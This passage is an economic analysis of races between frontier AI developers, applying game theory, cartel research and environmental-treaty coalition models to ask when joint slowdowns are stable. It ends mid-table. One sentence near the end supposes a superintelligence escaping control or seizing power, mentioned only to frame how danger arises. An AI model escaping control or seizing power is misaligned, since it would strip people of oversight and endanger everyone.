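The best common rule is close to a pause, since it leaves less than a thousandth of compute for capability research. Most of its benefit depends on a delay of more than four years. If the delay is limited to one year, the chance of catastrophe is still almost one in two.

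The same formulas yield the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of three developers can choose only between the common rule's 0.06% and full racing at 50%. With B = 1, one developer's payoffs are:

| What the other two do | It slows down | It races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow down | 1.59 | 2.24 |
| One slows down, one races | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Both race | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other two do, yet all three would prefer joint restraint (a payoff of 1.59 each) to a joint race (0.48 each). A developer that races while the other two slow down gets the temptation payoff, 2.24. Racing alone raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 39%, but it also raises that developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 96%.

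Racing means accepting a lot of danger, and it benefits the developer only because all it loses in a catastrophe is its own business and its chance of the prize. Suppose its leaders also counted a further loss of 2, equal to the company's expected value. Slowing down would then be slightly better in every row, and with only these two speeds available, this would be a harmony game. A developer that could choose a speed in between might still go slightly faster than the common rule allows.

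The number of developers matters because, with more of them, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller fraction of the danger it creates. With the prize fixed at 3B, a racing developer accepts a month only if it is worth at least 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Research shares rise from 11% to 50% to 95%, the most the model allows.

This result assumes that adding a developer does not add danger if everyone keeps the same pace. If each developer instead brings a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three developers, and each may race less hard as more join. Total danger still rises with every developer added, up to five, the most Gan tested. In all three models, then, a more crowded race is usually more dangerous, though for partly different reasons and with exceptions.

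### How much the contest explains

If the prize were awarded by lottery, three developers acting separately would put only 0.33% of compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Removing the contest therefore closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule (63 of 69 percentage points). This does not necessarily mean that the contest causes nine-tenths of the problem.

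The share of the gap that the contest accounts for depends on the order of removal. If each developer first has to count all the danger its own research creates, while the contest continues, it demands a monthly value of 2.75% and uses 3.1% of compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

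The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily, including better odds of winning the prize. Either force alone produces a slow race, and only the two together produce a race at 50%.

The starting level of danger also matters. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The table compares it with a lower figure.

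| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Monthly value a racing developer demands | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the lower case, the hazard externality explains more than the contest on average, and the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of only 5% to 10%. At that level, the model cannot reproduce a race at 50% if it includes any contest, because discounting and the hazard externality already push developers past 50%. People who think the danger is small would still see a race, but the prize would matter less.

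These figures are also somewhat circular. Gan chose k, which sets how strongly the market rewards an early arrival, so that three racing developers would put 50% of compute into research, rather than measuring it. The calculation therefore supports the conditional claim that if developers race that hard while facing that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain it, and something like a contest has to explain the rest.

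How decisive the contest is remains an open question, and other work suggests that it matters. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later model inspired by *Racing to the Precipice*, varies how much a small lead raises the probability of winning. For most parameter values, races where a small lead raises it more are at least as dangerous as the others.

### Limits on speed and effort on safety

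Developers still have a reason to race when they spend more on safety. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing developers put the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, whereas a common rule with the same safety share would bring it to 4.1%. More productive safety research also leads developers to speed up. If each month of it yields 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at an unchanged speed. Gan applies these results to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets each company set its own speed.

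A developer might also lose its reason to race if it could not get ahead. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and any developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward equally without changing the odds of winning. The research would bring danger forward in the same proportion as the developer's own payoff, so the developer would weigh the two as a common rule does. In the model, developers then slow to the common rule's pace even with no limit imposed on their speed. Real publication would fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges, because companies could publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

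Several simplifications limit how far the numbers apply to real companies. Each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it cannot slow down early and sprint at the end, or use a trigger strategy that responds when a rival pulls ahead. The developers in the model are also identical, although some real ones are months ahead of others.

The model also leaves out revenue during the race. Customers get 45% of compute in the baseline but pay nothing for it. If they did pay, the net effect could be to slow the race or speed it up. A developer would have a reason to move chips from research to customers, which would slow the race. But better models attract more customers, which would speed it up, and Abraham and colleagues' model suggests that such interim returns can make restraint harder to sustain.

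The share of compute that developers put into research also depends on how long a full-speed takeoff lasts. With k held at 0.075, the share is 95% for a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and 33% for one of 36 months. When the dangerous period is short, hurrying through it avoids more exposure, so the value of a month is lower. Removing the contest first still closes at least 91% of the gap at every length, provided the full-speed risk stays at 75%.

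### When one developer slows alone

A company might hope to lead by example. In the baseline, suppose one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% and sticks to it. The other two ease off only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Milder restraint has similar results:

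| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained | Chance of catastrophe, all restrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

An 18-point reduction is substantial, and people outside the industry might value it highly. But the restrained developer would bear almost all of the burden. It would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%.

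The rivals slow down at all because each now has one serious competitor instead of two, so a month's head start gains it slightly less. But Gan shows that, for small acts of restraint among equal developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3B for three developers, which is exactly the baseline value, and 15B for five. A prize of 3B is therefore just large enough to keep two rivals from speeding up, but four rivals would speed up.

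The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a more hopeful result. According to UChicago Harris, it shows that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to move more cautiously, because its competitors should slow down in response. In both models one developer's choice affects the others, but the direction and strength of the response differ, depending on how the prize compares with what the losing developer keeps. Neither result has been estimated from the behaviour of real AI companies, so a developer considering restraint can't count on others following.

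### The size of the prize in late 2026

Company filings give some idea of what the developers are competing for. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. In its prospectus, Anthropic valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion and effectively presented it as the market for its products, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Elon Musk's SpaceX had earlier claimed a market of $28.5 trillion. The research firm IDC put AI's cumulative effect on the world economy through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, which Anthropic thinks is probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These estimates cover whole markets and were chosen to attract investors, and no company could collect more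 than a fraction of them. People familiar with the share sale expected it to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

In Gan's model, developers' speed depends on p, the share of the total prize that depends on who arrives first, rather than on the size of the total alone. With k unchanged, cutting p from 50% to 25% lowers three racing developers' research share from 50% to 8.4%. If B and the prize both doubled, every developer would choose the same speed as before, because a catastrophe would also destroy twice as much. A larger market strengthens the temptation to race more directly if leaders weigh it against a loss that does not grow with the company, such as deaths in a catastrophe.

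The filings do not state p, but they contain some evidence about it. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it also returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive in practice, which suggests that customers respond to relative quality within months. But revenue kept rising, so a developer that falls behind briefly can keep a large business. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If its leaders believe that, they see p as high. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, and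 would still have to pay its bills during a slowdown.

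## Why a small group agrees more easily, and why each exit then matters more

Much of what economists know about joint restraint comes from studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less so that prices rise. Each member would earn more by secretly selling extra at the high price, much as a developer may gain by racing while its rivals hold back. A slowdown is meant to protect the public, which cartels usually harm, but the members face similar incentives, so research on how many firms can sustain a cartel is a reasonable place to start.

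### Terms, cheating and shares

Two developers have one relationship to negotiate, three have three, and five have ten. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, argue that larger groups find it harder to settle on an obvious set of terms, particularly when the members differ. They admit that little research supports this intuition.

Research is an awkward subject for an agreement, whatever the size of the group. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the economist George Stigler (1964) ranked possible subjects from clear, such as lobbying for a favourable law, to nebulous, such as the direction of research. Ivaldi and colleagues add that firms can watch each other closely and still disagree about what counts as a breach, for example whether a Christmas promotion does. Developers would have to decide whether a cheaper model or a better coding tool broke a promise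 to slow down.

Stigler's main concern was secret cheating. A firm that secretly cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, but rivals also lose customers by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem of telling cheating from chance to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, which would happen about 8% of the time with a fair die. If the player loses at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, for a total of 400 losses, they can be sure that the die is loaded.

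With more sellers, a cheat can take a few customers from each rival without alarming any of them. Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before a rival became suspicious, in a market with 100 customers of whom 90% normally stay with their supplier. With two sellers, the cheat can raise its sales by about 4%. With three, it can take 6% from each of two rivals, or 12% in all, and with five, about 22%. With ten, it can gain about 50%, but only 29% if the other nine pool what they know.

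These numbers don't apply to AI, because a developer that secretly trains a stronger model takes no customers until it releases the model, but having fewer companies to watch is still an advantage. Even in ordinary markets, though, Stigler found that the number of rivals had only a small effect on prices. Doubling the number of radio stations in an American county was associated with advertising rates about 5% lower, and that estimate was imprecise. His theory gives as much weight to the firms' relative sizes as to their number.

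A small group also gives each member a larger share of what the group achieves. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a member will provide a common benefit alone if its own share is worth more than the whole cost. Suppose that one developer's slowdown is worth 10 to the group in added safety and costs that developer 4. With two equal developers, its share is 5, so it slows down whatever the other does. With three, its share falls to 3.3, which is less than the cost, so it does not slow down. The same dilution produces the hazard externality in Gan's model.

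In *Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver objects that larger groups often do better in practice because they have more resources and more people who might contribute. The objection has some force for a slowdown, since more members could share the cost of inspections and each one brings more frontier development under restraint.

### Four are few and six are many

Even a binding agreement may fail, because each firm would rather stay out and let the others sign. Reinhard Selten (1973) isolated this problem in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*. In his model, n identical firms sell the same good, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm first decides whether to join negotiations, without knowing what the others decided. Those that join can sign binding limits on their output. Every firm then chooses how much to sell.

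In Selten's units, the firms can earn at most 1/4 together, so each gets 1/(4n) if all n sign. If one firm stays out, the others do best by limiting their joint output to 1/2. The outsider then sells 1/4 at a profit of 1/4 per unit, earning 1/16. It earns this much however many firms have signed, while each member's share shrinks as the group grows.

| Firms | Profit of each if all sign | Profit of a lone outsider | Chance that a cartel forms |
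| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.0625 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 1.3% |

With four firms, a firm that expects the other three to join earns the same profit whether it joins or stays out. Joining is still the better choice, because a firm that stays out does worse if another stays out too. With five, a firm that expects the other four to join prefers to stay out. Selten's solution treats identical firms alike, so each of the five joins with 53% probability. A cartel needs at least four of them to join, which happens 22% of the time.

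Five firms could do better by forming a cartel of four. Each member would earn 0.0312, slightly more than the 0.0304 that a firm can expect in Selten's solution. But the outsider would earn 0.0625, twice as much as a member, and no firm has more reason than another to accept the worse role. The firms may therefore fail to agree on who stays out.

Selten expected the line between few firms and many to move with costs and demand. It would also move for AI developers, because a developer that races outside the agreement endangers itself, unlike an outsider in Selten's model. The frontier has about five developers, but that number alone does not put them at the boundary in his model.

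Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, tested how the number of sellers affects collusion. They reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones, with groups of two, three, four and five sellers in the same set-up. A group counted as colluding if it produced less than the Nash equilibrium output. They found some collusion among pairs, while groups of three tended to produce the Nash amount. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced the Nash amount or more.

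The line is lower here than in Selten's model, probably because Selten's firms could sign binding limits and the experiment's participants could not. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a slowdown that rests on mutual restraint than to one backed by law. Several later experiments also found more collusion in smaller groups, but *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that two of them found it when participants could not communicate. AI developers can at least make public statements, and they face each other for longer than participants in a short experiment. In another team's 1,200-round experiment, groups of two and three competed hard at first and slowly became more collusive.

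### How patient the members must be

Ivaldi and colleagues give the textbook condition for a trigger strategy to sustain restraint without a contract. Suppose that n equal firms earn 1 together in every round in which all hold back, so that each gets 1/n. Let δ (delta) be the weight that a firm puts on the next round compared with this one. Holding back for good is worth

1/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(n(1 − δ)).

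A firm that defects takes the whole 1 for a single round. Competition then leaves everyone with nothing in all later rounds. Defecting is therefore worth 1, and restraint holds if 1/(n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The required weight is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. It rises because a defector in a larger group can take profit from more rivals and has a smaller share of its own to lose.

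If the shares are unequal, the member with the smallest share, s, is the most tempted to defect, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − s. If the weakest of three developers expects only 20% of the joint profit, the three need as much patience as five equal developers. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain when one member is well behind than when the same number of members are equal.

Taken literally, the condition is far too easy to meet, mainly because it assumes that the game continues after a defection, whereas one round of racing might win the contest for good. Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month implies a weight of 0.9975 on the following month, which under this condition would be enough to sustain restraint among 400 developers.

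Suppose that a defection has a probability w of settling the contest for good, after which the defector keeps the whole profit in every later round. Otherwise retaliation follows as before. The condition is then

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − w).

| Developers | w = 0 | w = 10% | w = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | impossible |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | impossible |

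Once w, the chance that a single defection would be decisive, reaches 1/n, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation among n developers. Two developers could in principle cooperate with that chance just under 50%, but five would need it to be below 20%.

Other assumptions also fail, and some of these failures make restraint harder. Companies that race still earn revenue, so a defector would keep some income after the others retaliate, and secret training could stay hidden for more than one round. Ivaldi and colleagues also list innovative markets among those where collusion is more difficult. Other failures make restraint easier, because a lead of a few months improves a developer's odds without winning it the whole prize, and a developer that defects increases its own risk of catastrophe, while a firm that cuts its prices takes no such risk.

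### What one exit undoes

A small group is easier to hold together, but each exit removes a larger share of the restraint. If every member contributes equally, one exit removes half of it in a group of two and a fifth in a group of five.

One developer's exit may remove more than its proportional share of the benefit of joint restraint. In Gan's model, when one of three developers leaves, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to 39%, which removes nearly half of that benefit (33 of 69 percentage points). In the simple model behind the stag hunt, a single racer creates the whole danger, so one exit removes the whole benefit, whatever the size of the group. Adding members then only makes an exit more likely. If each member independently has a 10% chance of leaving within a year, the chance of at least one exit is 19% for two developers and 41% for five.

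The damage an exit would do can also deter it. Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the whole project will end if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others. Similarly, a developer in a group of two can expect its exit to end the slowdown. In a group of five, the other four might carry on, so the developer that left would keep much of the safety and gain a head start.

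### Trusting several rivals at once

In the earlier stag hunt, a developer facing a 20% risk of catastrophe needed 44% confidence that its one rival would slow down. If safety depends on everyone slowing down, a developer with several rivals needs 44% confidence that all of them will. Suppose there are n developers, the rivals decide independently, and the developer assigns each rival the same probability t of slowing down. The chance that all n − 1 rivals slow down is tⁿ⁻¹, so t must be at least the (n − 1)th root of 0.44.

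| Developers | Confidence needed in each rival | Chance that all rivals hold back if t = 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 44% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 76% | 51% |
| 5 | 82% | 41% |

A developer that gave each rival an 80% chance of slowing down would slow down in a group of four but race in a group of five. The table keeps the 44% fixed, but in a fuller model it would change with the number of rivals, because the gains from the contest depend on that number.

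Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If a developer gives each of two rivals a 67% chance of holding back, the chance that both do could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. It is near the top of that range if both rivals respond to the same thing, such as an alarming accident or a government request, and near the bottom if each is more likely to race when it expects the other to hold back, as a free rider would.

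An agreement that could survive one defector would require much less trust. If a developer with four rivals needed 44% confidence that at least three of them would hold back, it would need only 58% confidence in each, compared with 82% if all four had to hold back.

### Easy to reach or wide enough

The easiest agreement to reach may leave out too much of the frontier. If only Anthropic and OpenAI cut their pace by half, a rival three months behind, as Google roughly was in October, could continue at full speed and catch up in six months. If Google also joined, the nearest American outsiders would be Meta and xAI, which were about seven months behind in July and would need about 14 months to catch up.

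Widening the agreement gives its members more time, but it also gives each newcomer bargaining power. Olson noted that a cartel often needs every firm in the market, because a single outsider can take the whole benefit by expanding its sales. A group that lobbies for lower taxes welcomes members but can succeed without some of them, because one firm's tax cut takes nothing from another. A slowdown resembles both, because lower danger benefits every developer but a head start comes at the others' expense. The more the head start matters, the closer the developers are to a cartel that needs everyone, in which any holdout can demand most of the gain. A developer that is months behind might insist on catching up before it slows down. The others could avoid that concession by leaving it out, but then they could hold back only until it caught up.

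## How defection payoffs set the size of a stable coalition

A coalition can end up smaller because it excludes a developer, because members leave, or because outsiders choose not to join even when everyone would welcome them. Economists who study cartels and environmental treaties have a standard test for the size at which parties stop leaving or joining, and the result depends on what each party would gain by defecting.

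### Internal and external stability

The test comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). In their model, some firms form a cartel that sets the price, and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the high price without limiting their output. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A coalition that meets both conditions is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no court to hold it together.

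Both conditions account for the effects of the move itself. A firm that leaves earns what outsiders earn after the cartel has shrunk and the price has dropped, not what they earn now. In an example with five firms, the formulas of d'Aspremont and colleagues give each member of a three-firm cartel a profit of 0.137, against 0.136 if it left. Each member of a four-firm cartel earns 0.149 but would earn 0.151 if it left. Under these formulas, three is the only stable size whenever the industry has more than three firms, so in a large industry the stable cartel includes only a tiny share of the firms.

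Environmental economists applied the same test to treaties on shared pollution, where a country that signs pays for its own cuts but every country benefits from the cleaner air. The founding papers are by Michael Hoel (1992), Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, summarize this early work as showing that often no coalition forms, and any that does is small. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, put the usual size at two or three countries.

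### Five developers

Suppose there are five equal developers, and each gets 0 if all of them race. Each developer that slows down makes everyone safer, which is worth 0.4 to each of the five, including itself. It also loses revenue and market position worth c. If k developers slow down, each of them gets 0.4k − c, and each of the others gets 0.4k.

As long as c is between 0.4 and 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that slows down gives up c and gets back only 0.4, so racing is better for it whatever the others do. Yet if all five slow down, each gets 2 − c, which is more than the 0 each gets if all race. The temptation payoff, for racing while the other four slow down, is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

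Each developer first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose together, and they slow down only if this leaves them better off than a joint race would. With c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Members that slow down | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | none outside | 1.6 |

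A pair would not slow down, because each member would get 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. This keeps a group of three together, because if one developer left, the other two would race and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2.

A coalition of four loses a member because the other three still gain by slowing down, so they continue after one leaves, and the developer that left gets 1.2 instead of 0.6. For the same reason, an outsider has no incentive to join a coalition of three, since joining would reduce its payoff from 1.2 to 0.6. The stable coalition therefore has three members.

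In general, the stable coalition is the smallest group that breaks even, where a group of k developers breaks even if 0.4k is more than c. Every member is pivotal, because the rest would stop slowing down if it left. With c = 1, the coalition has three members, but the rule does not determine which three developers join. An outsider gets six times as much as a member, so each developer would rather leave the slowdown to others, as in Selten's model.

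### Barrett's paradox

The table shows how the stable coalition changes with c, the cost of slowing down. Each developer that slows down adds 2 to the group's total payoff before subtracting this cost, so the group's net gain is 2 − c per coalition member.

| Cost, c | Gain from defecting alone (T − R) | Stable coalition | Total gain if all five slow down | Total gain from the stable coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
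| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Counterintuitively, the stable coalition grows as defection becomes more profitable. A higher cost c leaves members a thinner margin, so more of them are needed to break even and each one becomes indispensable. All five developers stay in the coalition only at c = 1.9, when full cooperation is worth 0.1 to each of them, while only two stay in at c = 0.7, when it is worth 1.3 each.

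Barrett concluded that in treaties generally, a self-enforcing agreement can have many members only when cooperation gains little. An earlier working paper, Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, similarly found large stable coalitions among countries whose pollution hardly affects one another, and these countries have the least reason to sign.

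The paradox concerns the share of the possible gain that a coalition achieves, and the total gain can rise even as that share falls. Suppose c is 1.5 and better safety research doubles the value of each slowdown to every developer, from 0.4 to 0.8. The stable coalition shrinks from four developers to two, but the total gain rises from 2 to 5. If all five developers slowed down, the gain would be 12.5.

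Differences between parties can make a coalition larger without making it much more effective. Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) in which large coalitions form only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little to the common good, so adding them doesn't cut emissions much more. A slowdown agreement could likewise attract companies that have little development to slow down.

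Gan's model of three developers has the same structure if each can choose only between full racing and the pace of the common rule. Two developers that slow down get 0.54 each, compared with 0.48 when all three race. If one left, the other would do better to race too, and both would get 0.48, so neither leaves. The third developer gets more by staying out than by joining, so it doesn't join. The two members gain so little that a small change in the numbers would undo the agreement.

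### What the others do after an exit

In the five-developer example, the coalition is stable because its members expect the others to give up if one leaves. If the others would instead keep slowing down whatever happens, perhaps because they have made public commitments or hope that the missing member will return, a developer that leaves saves c and loses only its own contribution to its own safety, 0.4. It is then better off leaving a coalition of any size, so no coalition is stable. If two developers firmly promised to slow down regardless, the third could safely race.

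A member may also be unsure whether the others would carry on if it left. With c = 1, a member of the group of three gets 0.2 by staying and 0.8 by leaving if the other two carry on, so it gains by leaving if it thinks the chance that they will is above 25%. The threshold is about 8% for the group of four at c = 1.5 and about 6% for the group of five at c = 1.9. The larger coalitions in the paradox are therefore the most fragile, because a member has reason to leave even if it only slightly suspects that the rest would be too slow or too principled to give up.

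At the opposite extreme, all five could agree to race if anyone leaves. Each would then compare 2 − c with 0, and the full coalition would hold for any c below 2. Economists disagree about whether to assume this kind of response. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts a pessimistic "small stable coalitions" thesis with an optimistic thesis that a coalition of everyone can be stable. The optimistic thesis relies on a threat that may not be believable. With c = 1, the four remaining developers get 0.6 each if they continue the slowdown after one leaves and 0 if they race, so carrying out the threat would hurt them as well as the developer that left.

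In real agreements, members can respond to an exit by slowing down a little less, as a cartel lowers its price, instead of carrying on unchanged or giving up. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) analyses this case for identical countries whose costs rise with the square of their effort. Each member puts in more effort when the coalition is larger, because it takes account of the benefit to all members. A country that leaves therefore benefits from more effort by the remaining members when the coalition is large. The only stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are and however serious the damage. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox".

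If five developers faced the same costs and benefits, a coalition of two would achieve less than a fifth of the gain available to all five. A coalition of three would achieve 45%, but its members would be indifferent between staying and leaving. Stable coalitions are therefore small even without the all-or-nothing choice in the five-developer example, but the result that a coalition grows as its cost rises depends on that choice.

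### Members that look ahead

All these versions consider one exit at a time, so a developer thinking of leaving a group of five assumes that the other four will stay, even if one of them would soon leave too. Theories of farsighted stability drop this assumption. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, describes the idea, which goes back to Chwe (1994) and to Ray and Vohra. An arrangement is stable in this sense if no group can start a chain of moves that ends in an outcome all of its members prefer.

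In the five-developer example with c = 0.7, following the chain doubles the coalition's size. The table assumes that exits are permanent and members leave one at a time.

| Members | Each member gets | Members left at the end of the chain | The first to leave ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |

A short-sighted member of the coalition of four would leave, expecting a payoff of 1.2 while the other three kept slowing down. A farsighted member would stay, because it expects that a coalition of three would lose another member. Only two developers would then be slowing down, and its payoff would be 0.8, less than the 0.9 it gets by staying. A coalition of two could also grow to four if two outsiders joined at the same time, since each would go from 0.8 to 0.9. Four members achieve 80% of the possible gain,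 compared with 40% for two.

Looking ahead does not always make a larger coalition stable. With c = 1, a developer that left a group of five would get 1.2 once the coalition had shrunk to three, more than the 1.0 it gets by staying, so three is still the only stable size. If there were six developers, all six could hold together, because each would get 1.4 by staying and a developer that left would again end up with 1.2. The effect is strongest when a small exit would lead to many more.

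Research on cartels has reached similar results. Kamijo and Nakanishi found that relatively large cartels can survive if firms look ahead and the cartel can adjust its price to influence outsiders. Grabisch and colleagues present farsightedness as a middle view between the optimistic error of assuming that the others will stay together and the pessimistic error of assuming that they will all leave.

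Heitzig models players who form and dissolve agreements over many periods. In this model, an agreement that covers everyone is never dissolved once it exists, however impatient the players are. With three players, such an agreement always forms. With more, players might keep forming and breaking smaller agreements, because those who profit from the current arrangement refuse to fix the division of gains on its terms.

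These results are encouraging for a handful of developers, but they depend on two assumptions. The model assumes that a player that quits an agreement ends it for everyone, so nobody can leave and profit from the full restraint of the rest. It also assumes that players can pay one another any amount. Competing companies would struggle to make such payments, which have a mixed record even where they are possible. Carraro and Siniscalco show that members can enlarge a coalition by paying outsiders to join, but only with some form of commitment. With c = 1, for example, three members could pay a fourth developer a total of 0.6 to join, which would match the 1.2 it had outside and leave them 0.4 each instead of 0.2. But any of the three could then leave and get 1.2, as long as the other members carried on.

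Nordhaus warns that free bargaining over payments can itself break up a group. If three countries share 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. Another pair can then overturn that split, and this can continue without end.

### When the fastest developer sets the danger

The five-developer example assumes that danger adds up, so each developer that slows down removes a fifth of it. If the danger instead depends only on the fastest developer, slowing down produces the gain of 2 when all five do it and no gain otherwise.

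With c = 1, four developers that slowed down without the fifth would each get −1, and no partial coalition is worth having. If any member leaves the full coalition, it saves its cost of 1 but loses 2 in safety, so its payoff falls from 1 to 0. All five therefore stay. When danger added up, the same five companies with the same costs could sustain a coalition of only three.

A developer that races alone may also gain h by taking business from the four that hold back. The temptation payoff, T, is then h, and the payoff from joint restraint, R, is 1. The full coalition is stable if R is at least T, so h must be at most 1. The game is then a stag hunt, and the coalition can hold without penalties if its members trust one another. If h is greater than 1, no coalition holds without penalties or retaliation, because no smaller coalition can replace the full one.

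*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar comparison for agreements between two rival blocs. It argues that the most stable type of agreement is the one under which defecting first adds least to a bloc's chance of winning the race. A larger reduction in the chance of catastrophe also helps, because a defector then has more to lose. So when the fastest developer determines the level of danger, greater benefits from cooperation make the coalition more stable, which is the reverse of Barrett's paradox.

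The right assumption depends on how the harm would come about. Danger adds up, as in Gan's model, when each developer's systems can fail separately, for example by causing an accident. Two careful companies out of five then reduce the danger even if the other three do nothing.

The fastest developer matters most if the first system past some level of capability decides the outcome for everyone, as in scenarios where a superintelligence escapes control or seizes power. Caution also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may suffer from the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several parties determines the result because any one of them can act alone. Some misuse follows the same pattern, since a criminal who needs help with a weapon can go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and restraint at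 the other companies does little to prevent this. Where the harm grows with the number of people who have access, the total danger is closer to the sum of the dangers from each developer. Most real dangers probably combine both patterns.

### A catastrophe at a known or unknown threshold

A danger can also stay low until total restraint falls below a critical amount. If everyone knows that amount and the group does exactly enough, even a small defection by one member brings the catastrophe on everyone, including the defector. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in this case.

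To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg play for money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

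If all ten buy 15 chips, a player who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15, so the game is a larger version of the stag hunt. In another version, a spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the purchases. Each chip above 100 then reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from its ordinary benefit), which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

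Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, and ten groups played each of the four versions.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss for each player | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
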